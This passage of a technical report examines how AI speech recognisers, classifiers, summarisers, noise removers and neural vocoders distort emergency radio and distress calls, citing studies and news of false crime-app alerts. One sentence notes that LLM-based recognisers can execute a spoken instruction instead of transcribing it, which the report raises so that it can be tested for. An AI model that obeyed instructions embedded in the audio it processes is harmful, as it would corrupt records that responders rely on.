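A transcript with a low WER can also contain fabricated text. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to company earnings calls and marked transcript text that had no counterpart in the audio. They found some in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error per sixteen words. A test for emergency use should therefore report the share of messages with fabricated text separately from WER.

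### The 2023 tests of Whisper

The best-known measurement dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They split the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran each segment through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May. Because fabricated text often changed between runs, they hand-checked segments whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words. They confirmed fabrication in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true share was probably higher, because this method missed any fabricated text that was identical in both runs.

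The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with fabricated text, and 38% of these had content the researchers classed as harmful, including violence, invented names or illnesses, and links to websites. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Fabrication was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), and longer pauses seem to be part of the reason.

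By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, it still produced fabricated text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues found no fabricated text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This conclusion was too strong because they had selected segments on which Whisper failed, so they could not find any on which only another service would fail.

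### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments found that recognisers from several companies fabricate text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent Chinese recognisers on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and similar noise. The table compares the results with those from two tests of Whisper.

| Recogniser | Recordings | Share with fabricated text | Tested by |
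|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 301,317 sounds, artificial noises and silences | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,168 everyday sounds | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1,000 difficult noise clips | 25.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Seed-ASR | The same 1,000 clips | 25.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Fun-ASR | The same 1,000 clips | 29.3% | Xu and colleagues |

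The rates for Whisper differ by a factor of two even though the model is the same. The studies used different sounds and different settings. Barański and colleagues set Whisper to English, while Zolkepli let it detect the language. The rates also depend on what counts as text. If a lone full stop counts, Whisper large-v3 produced text for every one of Zolkepli's clips without speech.

The kind of recording makes an even larger difference. Zolkepli checked transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words where a speech detector found no speech. With Whisper large-v3, 54.7% of clips from a collection of noisy online videos showed one of these signs, compared with 2.9% of clips from meetings with distant microphones and 0.05% of clips from a parliament. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two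 recognisers built on language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, rarely fabricated text on parliamentary speech but did so on up to 20% of noisier telephone recordings.

The seven recognisers tested in *HALAS*, including Whisper and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet, fabricated text on 21% to 44% of 3,611 segments. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed. The most common fabrications included "okay", "yeah" and "yes". These are harmless fillers on an earnings call, but an "okay" that nobody said would look like an acknowledgement of an order in a radio log.

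Recognisers built on language models can also fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation, the loss of large parts of the speech, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Radio traffic consists largely of instructions, so a service should test for this last failure.

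### What this suggests for radio

The studies of police and public safety radio in the previous section did not separate invented words from misheard ones, so nobody knows how many of the words Whisper added in Chicago were fabricated. *SeaAlert* has the same limitation. On its simulated distress calls, Whisper's average WER was 29.6% with medium noise and 36.2% with high noise, but neither figure isolates fabricated text.

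There is good reason to expect fabrication on radio, because many transmissions are short, some contain only a burst of static, and a stuck button can transmit engine noise for minutes. But many receivers go silent when no signal arrives, and recorders on digital systems often store only actual transmissions. A recogniser on such a system would process much less empty audio than in the experiments, so its fabrication rate could be far lower than the rates in the table. A control room could easily measure its own rate by running the software on a few thousand of its recordings in which nobody speaks and counting the transcripts that are not empty.

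Training on local radio may also change what the software invents. A recogniser trained on police traffic would probably invent police phrases, which a dispatcher would find much harder to spot than "thanks for watching". This too is an inference, as nobody seems to have tested it.

### Remedies, and how each can delete a real call

Suppose the Nora Jane's skipper calls from a handheld set at the edge of its range, in a voice barely louder than the static. Every remedy for fabricated text makes the software more likely to print nothing, so it could miss this call. In their work on whispered speech, Xu and colleagues write that a recogniser more sensitive to faint voices is also more likely to transcribe noise. Their noise test included some clips with very faint speech under heavy noise and counted any text for them as an error, whereas a coast guard would want at least an alert.

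A speech detector, also called a voice activity detector, estimates whether each short stretch of audio contains a voice and passes only those stretches to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after clear speech, which raised Whisper's WER to 105%. With a detector called Silero, the WER fell to 8%, and the share of transcripts with detectable fabrication fell from 21% to 0.2%. Another detector, WebRTC, only reduced the WER to 68%. However, the test used speech that Whisper could already transcribe correctly. If the detector mistakes the skipper's voice for static, the recogniser never receives the call, and the transcript is blank, just as if nobody had called. If only the software is monitoring the channel, nobody would know about the call.

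A second safeguard is to discard low-confidence output. Whisper's standard software can reject text when the model gave its words a low average probability, although Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a common program for running such models, lacks this setting. However, model confidence partly reflects how ordinary the text is. Because "Thank you" is likely in almost any context and "Nora Jane" under static is unlikely, a threshold might well keep a fabricated "Thank you" and discard a distress call containing "Nora Jane".

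More elaborate detectors also make many mistakes. The best one in *HALAS*, which uses the decoder's internal state, caught 58.5% of Whisper large-v3's fabrications, but 46% of the transcripts it flagged contained none. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 9% of the transcripts without fabrication. If 1% of radio messages led to fabricated text and the same rates applied, it would flag about 920 of every 10,000 messages, and fewer than 60 of those would contain fabrications. Automatically deleting every flagged transcript would therefore remove hundreds that contained no fabrication.

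Retraining a recogniser on noise teaches it to leave the transcript empty when nobody speaks. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had adapted to Malay and trained partly on noise. It produced words for 9.3% of everyday sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it was based on. But it also recovered fewer short spoken phrases, 41.1% compared with 68.0%, and produced nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase, as callers do when they start a distress call with "mayday mayday mayday". The specialisation in Malay may account for some of the loss, since the phrases came from 83 languages.

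Zolkepli's own experiment separates the two effects better. It compared pairs of retrained models that differed only in whether their training data included 22,845 synthetic speech recordings of Whisper's stock phrases. Unmodified Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the test phrases. Most models retrained without the added recordings recovered 60% or less, even though their WER on clean English hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the damage. Adding the recordings improved recovery in 32 of 33 pairs and reduced fabrication in 31. The best model recovered 82.7% of phrases and wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, but on 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without speech. The test phrases were synthetic and resembled the training phrases, so the gain for a frightened voice on marine VHF could be much smaller.

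The last remedy is to let the recogniser print "unintelligible". For a distress call, this is better than a blank because it records that someone transmitted. But the recogniser can also print it in place of words that a person could make out. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a recogniser on Chicago transcripts that contained such a mark, one version's most common error was printing it instead of "the". Losing "the" is harmless, but the same error on "mayday" would hide the call from a keyword alert, and a dispatcher who sees the mark dozens of times an hour may stop playing the recordings. The mark is safest when it covers only the doubtful words. A watch officer who reads "Mayday, unintelligible, taking water, three persons" knows that a boat is sinking and that they need to ask for its position.

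## Misinterpretation: when software draws the wrong meaning

Software can misinterpret a message even when the transcript is word-perfect. It may put the message in the wrong category, summarise it wrongly, place it at the wrong point on a map, or raise an alert that the words do not justify. *SeaAlert*, the most detailed test on distress calls, used synthetic messages. Both of its main classifiers put about a third of them in the wrong category even when the text had no recognition errors. On real police radio, the evidence comes mostly from false alerts by scanner apps for the public. These cases show how the errors arise, but nobody knows how common they are.

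### How software gets from words to an alert

Several programs usually run in sequence after the recogniser. A classifier assigns each message to a category such as "distress" or "routine". An extraction program picks out details such as the vessel's name, and a mapping program turns a spoken address into a point on a map. A language model may then write a summary, and a rule determines who gets an alert.

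A simple classifier counts the words in a message and ignores their order, so researchers call its input a "bag of words". For each category c, it calculates a score:

s_c = b_c + w_(c,1) × n₁ + w_(c,2) × n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of times the first word in the classifier's vocabulary appears in the message, w_(c,1) is that word's weight for the category, and b_c is a starting value. The classifier learns the weights from labelled examples and picks the category with the highest score. "Mayday" gets a large weight for distress. The formula doesn't include word order, so "we are drifting, not sinking" and "we are sinking, not drifting" get identical scores.

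A transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, represents each word in the context of the others, so it can distinguish a mayday call from "cancel my mayday". But it learns from examples, and if nearly every "mayday" in its training data came from a vessel in trouble, the word may remain strong evidence of distress even in the cancellation.

A tester can tell misinterpretation from mistranscription by replacing the transcript with a correct one and running the later programs again. If the output is still wrong, those programs misinterpreted the message. For example, if an officer orders "do not enter the engine room" and the recogniser drops "not", that is a mistranscription, which a better recogniser could fix. If the transcript contains "not" but the summary leaves it out, that is a misinterpretation, and a better recogniser would not help.

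Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* describes a misinterpretation of body-camera audio. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing Draft One, Axon software that drafts police reports from such audio. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the draft said that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had treated the film's words about a frog as an account of what happened at the scene. The officer caught the error before submitting the report. A radio microphone left open near a television could cause the same mistake.

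### Cases that test the definition

Here are six invented messages. Assume that the transcript of each is perfect.

| Message | Meaning | Possible misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Mayday relay, this is motor vessel Carrick. Fishing vessel Nora Jane is taking water." | The Nora Jane needs help | The Carrick needs help |
| "This is Nora Jane. Cancel my mayday. The pumps are holding." | The caller reports that the emergency is over | A second distress call |
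| "Exercise, exercise, exercise. Mayday, this is training vessel Sorrel." | Nobody is in danger | A vessel in distress |
| "Do not enter the engine room." | Stay out | An order to enter |
| "Ten fifty at Main and Third." | Depends on the agency's list of codes | The meaning in another agency's list |
| "Affirmative, go ahead." | Depends on the question | Permission for something else |

Whether an output is wrong depends on what it means. A flag that means only "this message contains the word 'mayday'" is correct for the first three messages. If the flag means "vessel in distress", it is wrong for the cancelled call and the exercise. It is right for the relayed call, but a program that then looks up the sender's position would send the lifeboat to the Carrick, which is in no danger.

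In the last two messages, the words alone do not determine the meaning. If "ten fifty" means a traffic crash in one county and a disorderly crowd in the next, the software needs the right county's code list. "Affirmative, go ahead" makes sense only with the question it answers, which may have come several transmissions earlier, with another conversation in between. Software that processes each transmission separately can only guess, so "unclear" would be the best output.

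Combining more traffic can also cause errors, as it did in Waco, Texas, in July 2026. In KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*, police spokesperson Cierra Shipley explained that an app had merged traffic from a back channel with the main channel and reported an officer injured in a shooting, when police were holding a training exercise. Officers presumably knew from the channel that the shooting was not real, and merging the channels removed that clue.

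### What SeaAlert measured

*SeaAlert* used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write 1,872 messages, divided equally among distress, urgency, safety and routine. The international signal words for the first three are "mayday", "pan-pan" (an urgent problem without immediate danger to life) and "securite" (a warning to other vessels). The researchers deliberately left the signal word out of some messages. A speech synthesiser with 109 voices read the messages aloud, and the researchers added simulated VHF noise at two levels. Whisper then transcribed the audio with about one error for every three words.

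The researchers then compared logistic regression, a bag-of-words classifier like the one above, with RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of messages given a category's label that belong in that category) and recall (the share of messages in a category that get its label). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average F1 across the four categories.

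| Result | Logistic regression | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean text | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Distress messages recognised in clean text | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| Macro-F1 on clean text | 0.674 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 with high noise | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Loss of F1 for distress | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss of F1 for safety | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Trap messages classified correctly | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

RoBERTa missed one distress message in five even though every word in the text it received was correct. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each message to fit a category chosen in advance. Without a signal word, a message about a drifting boat could reasonably belong to two categories. Having watch officers classify the same messages would show how much of the error comes from this ambiguity.

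*SeaAlert* concludes that RoBERTa copes better with noise than logistic regression does. This is true on average, but most of the difference comes from the safety category, where logistic regression almost completely failed. On distress messages, which matter most to a coast guard, noise reduced the performance of both classifiers by about the same amount, and logistic regression stayed slightly ahead.

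Both classifiers relied heavily on signal words and did much worse on messages without them. At high noise, 27.1% of the signal words were lost or garbled in transcription. In one example, "pan pan" was transcribed as "pam pam", and logistic regression changed its classification from urgency to routine, while RoBERTa still classified the message correctly. The same problem can occur without noise if a frightened skipper never says "mayday".

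The researchers wrote the 15 trap messages by hand, and they resemble several of the hard cases above. Each classifier misclassified all three drills, three of the four negations and one of the two relayed calls. Logistic regression got 4 of the 15 messages right, about what random guessing among four categories would get. Fifteen messages are too few to rank the two classifiers. Both classifiers are also old designs. A large language model from 2026 would probably recognise "exercise, exercise, exercise" easily, but the test did not include such a model.

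*SeaAlert* also compared GPT-4o-mini with rules that extract details by looking for fixed patterns, such as a nine-digit number. At high noise, GPT-4o-mini did better on every detail, especially call signs, positions and ships' nine-digit identity numbers. However, for most details the scoring accepted any answer at least 70% similar to the truth. An identity number with two wrong digits is still about 78% similar, so it would count as correct. A position with "two nine" instead of "two five", as in the Nora Jane example, would also pass.

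In another check, Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the same details from the high-noise transcripts, and a person reviewed a sample of 48 messages. The type of incident and the location each matched the original in 44 of the 48, and the number of people in 35. The vessel's name matched in only 23, the call sign in 8, and the identity number in 9 of the 47 messages that had one. A summary based on such transcripts would often describe the emergency correctly but name the wrong vessel. Some of the 44 locations may contain a wrong digit if the reviewer accepted near matches.

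Synthetic data lets researchers test several methods on identical messages, which real distress calls rarely allow. But GPT-4o-mini both wrote the messages and extracted the details, so the wording may have suited it unusually well. Two of the published examples, from different vessels, share the identity number 123456789, which a language model could complete from the first few digits. The test also cannot show how real callers depart from procedure. The researchers ask for validation on real VHF traffic before anyone uses such a system operationally.

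### False alerts from public scanner apps

CrimeRadar is a free app that uses AI to summarise emergency radio traffic and map possible incidents for the public. It is not a dispatch system, and many of the errors below would be obvious to a dispatcher, who also has the record of the original call and knows where each unit is. The app is still relevant because dispatch tools can follow much the same steps: transcribing speech, summarising it, mapping the incident and sending an alert.

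The false alert in Bend, Oregon, in late 2025 began when an officer accidentally set off an alarm at "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where police take children shopping for toys, according to a BBC investigation relayed in The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology*. The Athol Daily News reports that it was a "man down" alarm and describes the recording as murky but clear enough for a listener to make out the event's name. The software turned "shop" into "shot". In *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the Bend police communications manager, Sheila Miller, who said the app then suggested that someone had shot an officer on duty.

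The software's first error in Bend was therefore to mistranscribe one consonant. But "shot with a cop" is an odd phrase, and the software turned it into a plausible story instead of treating it as doubtful. The "man down" alarm may have made that story seem more likely. Nobody outside the company can test this without the software's transcript and the summary's other inputs.

On 27 April 2026, Police Chief James Sullivan of Orange, Massachusetts, made a routine radio request for a cruiser to check whether a certain person was at Town Hall. The app's summary turned that person's name into "shooter at Town Hall", the Athol Daily News reports. The claim appeared on social media, and a dispatcher in the neighbouring town of Athol alerted the police chief there, whose call to Sullivan cleared up the mistake.

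The same app had falsely reported a shooting at an elementary school in Mount Vernon, Missouri, 17 days earlier, and school officials had acted on their emergency plan. Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* quotes the company's explanation that its system transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". Officers say "show me out at" to have a dispatcher log their arrival. The company said it had strengthened its checks on incidents involving schools and firearms. A spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that the Orange report nevertheless did not meet the app's criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents.

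Other alerts put an incident in the wrong place. In December 2025, the app reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. The police said the app had transcribed dispatches from other jurisdictions, including Randolph and Jackson counties, according to KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). KBIA (2025) adds that the app's report mentioned a "Genevieve County"; Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County but no Genevieve County. In Longmont, Colorado, the app reported an apartment fire, but Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* found that the linked audio gave no location. The city had received no reports of such a fire.

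A summary can also describe an incident correctly but give the wrong time. In Greenfield, Massachusetts, the app's account of an incident at a shop on 30 July 2026 matched the police chief's, but the app gave the time as 6:32 p.m., while the emergency call came in at 9:32 p.m. The three-hour gap matches the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so the cause may be a faulty time-zone conversion. An error like this could lead a dispatcher searching for related calls to miss the connection.

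Cowboy State Daily's *AI Dispatch App Reports Man Killed At Gillette Apartments* (2026) describes a November 2026 case in Gillette, Wyoming, in which an AI dispatch app reported a possible homicide of a man behind an apartment complex. At that time and place, sheriff's deputies had made a traffic stop and arrested a woman on a warrant. Lieutenant Dan Maul reviewed the incident and could not tell what the software might have turned into "homicide". The cause could be fabricated text, a mistranscribed word or radio traffic from somewhere else, and a user had also edited the entry. A control room would need to keep the audio, the transcript and every later output to find out which step had failed.

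The alerts in these reports are not a random sample, because a false alert about a shooting is more likely to make news than a correct one about shoplifting. Cowboy State Daily reports an estimated 4.6 million Android downloads of CrimeRadar, but that figure does not measure how often its alerts are false. Review before publication would probably catch some of the errors. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports that another app, Citizen, changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident", which a reviewer would question.

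Disclaimers are a weaker safeguard against false alerts. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* reports that CrimeRadar shows a disclaimer when a user clicks into an alert, so someone who reads only the notification may not see it. People may also phone the police to verify an alert. Cindy Hunter, the dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, told the Athol Daily News that such calls can keep dispatchers from helping with emergencies.

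### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose that a channel carries 10,000 transmissions and that 2 of them are distress calls. A hypothetical detector raises an alert for 95% of distress calls and for 1% of all other transmissions. On average, it produces 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alerts and 0.01 × 9,998 ≈ 100 false ones. If p is the share of transmissions that are distress calls, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that an alert is true is:

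d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)) = 1.9 / 101.9 ≈ 1.9%

Although the detector classifies 99% of transmissions correctly, only about one alert in 54 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%, or one false alert for every 5,300 or so ordinary transmissions.

The same arithmetic shows why precision measured on the balanced categories in *SeaAlert* is a poor guide to precision on a live channel. On clean text, RoBERTa's recall and F1 for distress were both about 0.80, so its precision was also about 80%. A quarter of the messages were in the distress category, so it wrongly labelled about 6.7% of the others as distress. At that rate, the channel with 10,000 transmissions would produce about 670 false alerts and 1.6 true ones, a precision of about 0.2%. The actual figure could be much better, because real channels carry mostly routine traffic,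 which is easier to tell from distress than an urgency message is.

Whether 100 false alerts are too many depends on who else is listening. An operator who spends ten seconds replaying each one needs about 17 minutes in total. On a channel that nobody else is following, the operator would find nearly two distress calls in that time.

The gain is much smaller if a watch officer already hears 98% of distress calls. The officer then misses 0.04 calls per 10,000 transmissions, and the detector catches 0.038 of those 0.04 if its misses are unrelated to the officer's. It therefore catches one extra call for about every 2,600 false alerts, which take about seven hours to replay. A rescue service might well accept that much listening to save a crew. But people and software probably both miss the faintest calls, which would make the gain smaller still. The calculation also leaves out how thousands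 of false alerts affect an operator's response to the next one.

The U.S. Coast Guard (2024) treats every distress broadcast as legitimate unless proven otherwise. The caller doesn't have to say "mayday", because words such as "help", "trouble" or "sinking" can also indicate distress. A keyword detector that listens only for "mayday" would miss a skipper who says "we're sinking", but adding "trouble" to its list would raise an alert for many boats with engine trouble.

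The U.S. Coast Guard's rule makes sense because people can die when a real call is ignored, but the agency also warns that false distress broadcasts waste resources, endanger responders and hinder genuine calls. If the Coast Guard treated every software alert as a distress broadcast, the hypothetical detector would trigger about 100 needless responses for every two real ones. A better approach is to play the recording after an alert and apply the rule to what the caller said. Software also shouldn't be able to dismiss a call by itself, since a label such as "exercise" or "routine" does not prove that nobody is in danger.

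### Hoax calls and synthetic voices

If someone sends a hoax mayday, the recogniser can get every word right and the classifier can correctly label it a distress message, although no vessel is sinking. The summary "caller reports a sinking vessel" would be accurate, but "vessel sinking" would present the claim as fact. Honest mistakes cause the same problem. As Maul told Cowboy State Daily, something said on the radio is not necessarily what is happening, and officers sometimes pass on details from frightened or mistaken witnesses. A useful summary therefore identifies who made each claim.

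Anyone who knowingly sends a false distress call in the United States risks up to six years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 and the cost of the search, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Investigators first have to find the caller. Honings, writing for the Coast Guard, describes an older project that combined better direction finding with voice analysis by Carnegie Mellon University. Voice analysis is less useful if the caller uses a synthetic voice, and Tangermann notes that scammers already clone voices with AI. Direction finding would still work because it locates the transmitter. A synthetic voice may also be easier to transcribe than a frightened person's, so a clean transcript doesn't show that a call is genuine.

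## Altered and replaced voice: when the listener no longer hears the speaker

AI in the channel changes or replaces the voice that an operator hears. A noise remover is meant to keep the speech and delete everything else. A neural vocoder rebuilds speech from very few bits. Other systems send only text, or a synthetic voice that speaks a translation. Any of these can give the operator a clear word that the speaker never said. Researchers have seen this with noise removers and neural vocoders, but mostly in laboratory recordings rather than radio traffic. The best evidence from emergency radio is a 2008 test of digital P25 radio, which used a vocoder the industry had chosen in 1992. When safety alarms sounded near the speaker, public safety staff understood far less over P25 than over analogue radio.

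### Clear sound and correct words

Sound quality is how clean and natural speech sounds, while intelligibility is the share of words listeners identify correctly. Quality tests usually ask people to rate recordings, often from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. If a noise remover turned the "five" in the Nora Jane's latitude into a crisp "nine", a listener who didn't know the true position could still rate the recording highly.

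The Modified Rhyme Test measures intelligibility. A listener hears "Please select the word", followed by a single word, and picks that word from a list of six, such as "bed", "led", "fed", "red", "wed" and "shed". The words on each list differ only in their first or last consonant. The score allows for lucky guesses. If R is the share of right answers, W the share of wrong ones and n the number of choices, the adjusted score is:

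R_A = R − W / (n − 1)

Someone who guesses every time gets about one answer in six right, for a score of 1/6 − (5/6)/5 = 0. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

The test suits radio because the sentence gives no clue to the word, so the listener must identify it by sound alone, as with a digit in a reported position. It also focuses on consonants, which noise and narrow channels damage easily. But real messages usually provide some context, and an operator can ask for a repeat, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean half of all messages fail.

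### The firefighter radio tests

Fire departments in Boise, Phoenix and elsewhere had complained about P25 in noisy conditions. *Intelligibility of Selected Radio Systems in the Presence of Fireground Noise* (Atkinson and Catellier, 2008) measured the problem. Atkinson and Catellier played recorded sentences through a dummy's mouth, usually into a firefighter's breathing mask, with noise from fire scenes around it. They then sent the sound through an analogue radio and two versions of P25, and thirty public safety staff took the rhyme test.

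| Conditions around the speaker | Analogue | Original P25 | Enhanced P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no noise | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.800 |
| No mask, fire engine pump | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.470 |
| Mask, no noise | 0.785 | 0.522 | 0.591 |
| Mask, two PASS alarms | 0.581 | 0.152 | 0.206 |
| Mask, low-air alarm | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.115 |
| Mask, hose with fog nozzle | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Mask, chainsaw | 0.064 | 0.019 | −0.002 |
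| Mask, rotary saw | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Mask with voice amplifier, rotary saw | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.092 |

A PASS (personal alert safety system) alarm sounds when a firefighter is incapacitated or needs help. The test used two alarms to represent a rescuer reporting two colleagues down. Before correction for guessing, listeners chose the right word about 65% of the time over analogue and 34% over enhanced P25. With the noise of the saws and the hose, they understood almost nothing over any radio.

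In response to the results, some fire departments demanded to keep analogue equipment, according to Urgent Communications' *Radio tests in fireground environment set for early 2010* (2009). Developers also improved the vocoder, and the fire chiefs' association changed its advice on where to hold the microphone.

In their follow-up, *Intelligibility of Analog FM and Updated P25 Radio Systems*, Atkinson and Catellier (2013) tested the updated vocoder with 52 listeners and added a weak radio signal. This time they simulated the radios in software.

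| Conditions around the speaker | Analogue, strong signal | P25, strong signal | Analogue, weak signal | P25, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no noise | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.701 | 0.876 |
| Mask, no noise | 0.754 | 0.692 | 0.484 | 0.694 |
| Mask, PASS alarm | 0.606 | 0.499 | 0.339 | 0.488 |
| Mask with internal microphone, PASS alarm | 0.800 | 0.707 | No valid result | 0.718 |
| No mask, night club | 0.683 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.530 |

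With the PASS alarm and a strong signal, P25's score rose from 0.206 in the 2008 test to 0.499 in the later one, while the analogue score hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from placing the microphone directly against the mask instead of an inch away. The two tests cannot separate this effect from that of the new vocoder.

Analogue still performed better than P25 in noisy surroundings when the signal was strong. P25 performed better only when the signal was weak, and in the night club the two didn't differ significantly even then. P25 can correct many of the bit errors that a weak signal causes, whereas on analogue a weak signal adds static. The test used only one level of weak signal, so it doesn't show at what signal level P25 would begin to fail.

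The engineers who chose P25's vocoder in 1992 had also tested it first, but Atkinson and Catellier found that the rhyme test revealed many more differences between radios than earlier tests based on quality ratings. A service considering AI noise removal should therefore test intelligibility before buying, using its own masks, alarms and engines. It should test noise at the microphone separately from a weak signal. Averaging the two would have hidden that each type of radio was better in different conditions. The service should also compare the software with simpler fixes. Moving the microphone inside the mask raised P25's score with the PASS alarm by about 0.21, twice the remaining gap to analogue.

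The same laboratory also tested a later technology, a mobile telephone codec that the American public safety broadband network might use, while that network was still being planned. Atkinson, Voran and Catellier (2012) reported this work in *Intelligibility of the Adaptive Multi-Rate Speech Coder in Emergency-Response Environments*.

### Noise removal

One common kind of neural noise remover works like a large bank of volume controls. It splits the sound into short slices and narrow bands of pitch. For each piece, it estimates a number M, which is close to 1 where speech dominates and close to 0 where noise does. It then multiplies the measured strength of the sound, |X|, by that number:

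Ŝ = M × |X|

Here Ŝ is the estimated strength of the speech alone. The software mostly turns sound down, so it tends to delete speech rather than invent it. The F in "five" resembles hiss, so the software can remove it along with the static.

A generative noise remover produces new speech that fits the noisy recording and resembles the clean speech in its training data. It can restore a consonant that noise has covered, but when the recording contains too little information, the training data largely determine what the listener hears, as they do when a speech recogniser transcribes static. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (Wang, 2026) describes this problem in noise removers built on language models, which can produce natural-sounding speech with the wrong words when noise is severe. Wang trained the software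 to extract the same features from noisy speech as from clean speech, which reduced the errors, most clearly in heavy noise and echo.

*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) describes an international competition in which some generative systems had no Japanese in their training data. When these systems processed Japanese speech in heavy noise, the output sometimes resembled English or another European language. A coast guard that hears ships from many countries would need to test a noise remover on more than its own language.

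Listeners in the competition nevertheless preferred some generative systems to the leading non-generative one. They rated overall quality without hearing the original speech, so they could hardly penalise a system for saying the wrong word in a natural voice. The organisers concluded that such tests also need to check whether the words and the speaker's identity are preserved.

### Neural vocoders

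P25's conventional vocoder originally used 7,200 bits per second, including error correction. A neural vocoder, which researchers usually call a neural codec, can use far fewer. Its encoder replaces each short stretch of speech with the number of the nearest entry in a learned table, and the radio sends only these numbers. A decoder at the other end turns them back into sound.

If the table is too small, two different speech sounds can share an entry. A single number may also have to represent more than one sound. An older decoder might then produce a blurred sound, but a generative decoder can produce one that is clear and plausible but wrong. In *From Hallucination to Articulation*, Yi and Kim (2026) call this "phoneme hallucination" (a phoneme is a basic speech sound, such as B or P). They studied a codec that used only 187.5 bits per second and tried several ways to train it.

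| Speech | Word error rate (WER) with Whisper | WER with wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.95% | 1.74% |
| Codec before extra training | 3.04% | 8.82% |
| Codec trained to preserve speech features | 3.33% | 11.2% |
| Codec trained with a speech recogniser | 1.45% | 4.56% |

Eleven audio experts rated the codec's speech as significantly closer to the original when the codec was trained to preserve speech features. But eighteen English speakers who compared the speech with the written text found no significant improvement, and both speech recognisers made slightly more errors. The codec trained with a recogniser preserved the words best. All the recordings came from one person reading aloud in quiet conditions, so error rates on a noisy radio channel could be much higher.

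The two recognisers also give quite different impressions of the damage. Whisper relies more on surrounding words and may output the right word even when the sound is damaged. A listening experiment in *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that modern recognisers matched people's word errors better than simpler ones did, but that their use of context could hide acoustic damage. A low WER therefore can't replace a rhyme test, especially for digits.

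Other codec tests show the same gap between quality and intelligibility. In *VoCodec*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe their competition entry, a neural codec preceded by a noise remover. The organisers used the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, a related test in which listeners choose between only two words, scored from −100 to 100.

| Test of the codec with noise removal | Competition's baseline system | Yang and colleagues' system |
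|---|---|---|
| Quality of clean speech at 1,000 bits per second (0 to 100) | 21.2 | 58.6 |
| Rhyme test, clean speech at 1,000 bits per second | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Quality of noisy speech at 6,000 bits per second (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.89 |
| Rhyme test, noisy speech at 6,000 bits per second | 68.2 | 66.4 |

The new system sounded much better than the baseline but was about equally intelligible. Without a significance test, its slightly lower intelligibility in noise may be due to chance. In a separate part of the competition, the codec without the noise remover scored 83.0 on clean speech at 1,000 bits per second, so better sound and better intelligibility can go together. The noise remover, or the retraining that came with it, may have lowered the system's score by several points.

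*Reconstruct! Don't Encode* (2026) found a similar pattern across a wider range of codecs. Two low-bitrate codecs had the best quality scores in their groups, but low-bitrate codecs were generally slightly less intelligible, with especially severe losses on more difficult recordings. One possible reason is that a small model with few bits preserves natural sound by giving up clarity in the words.

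### Cleaning audio before speech recognition

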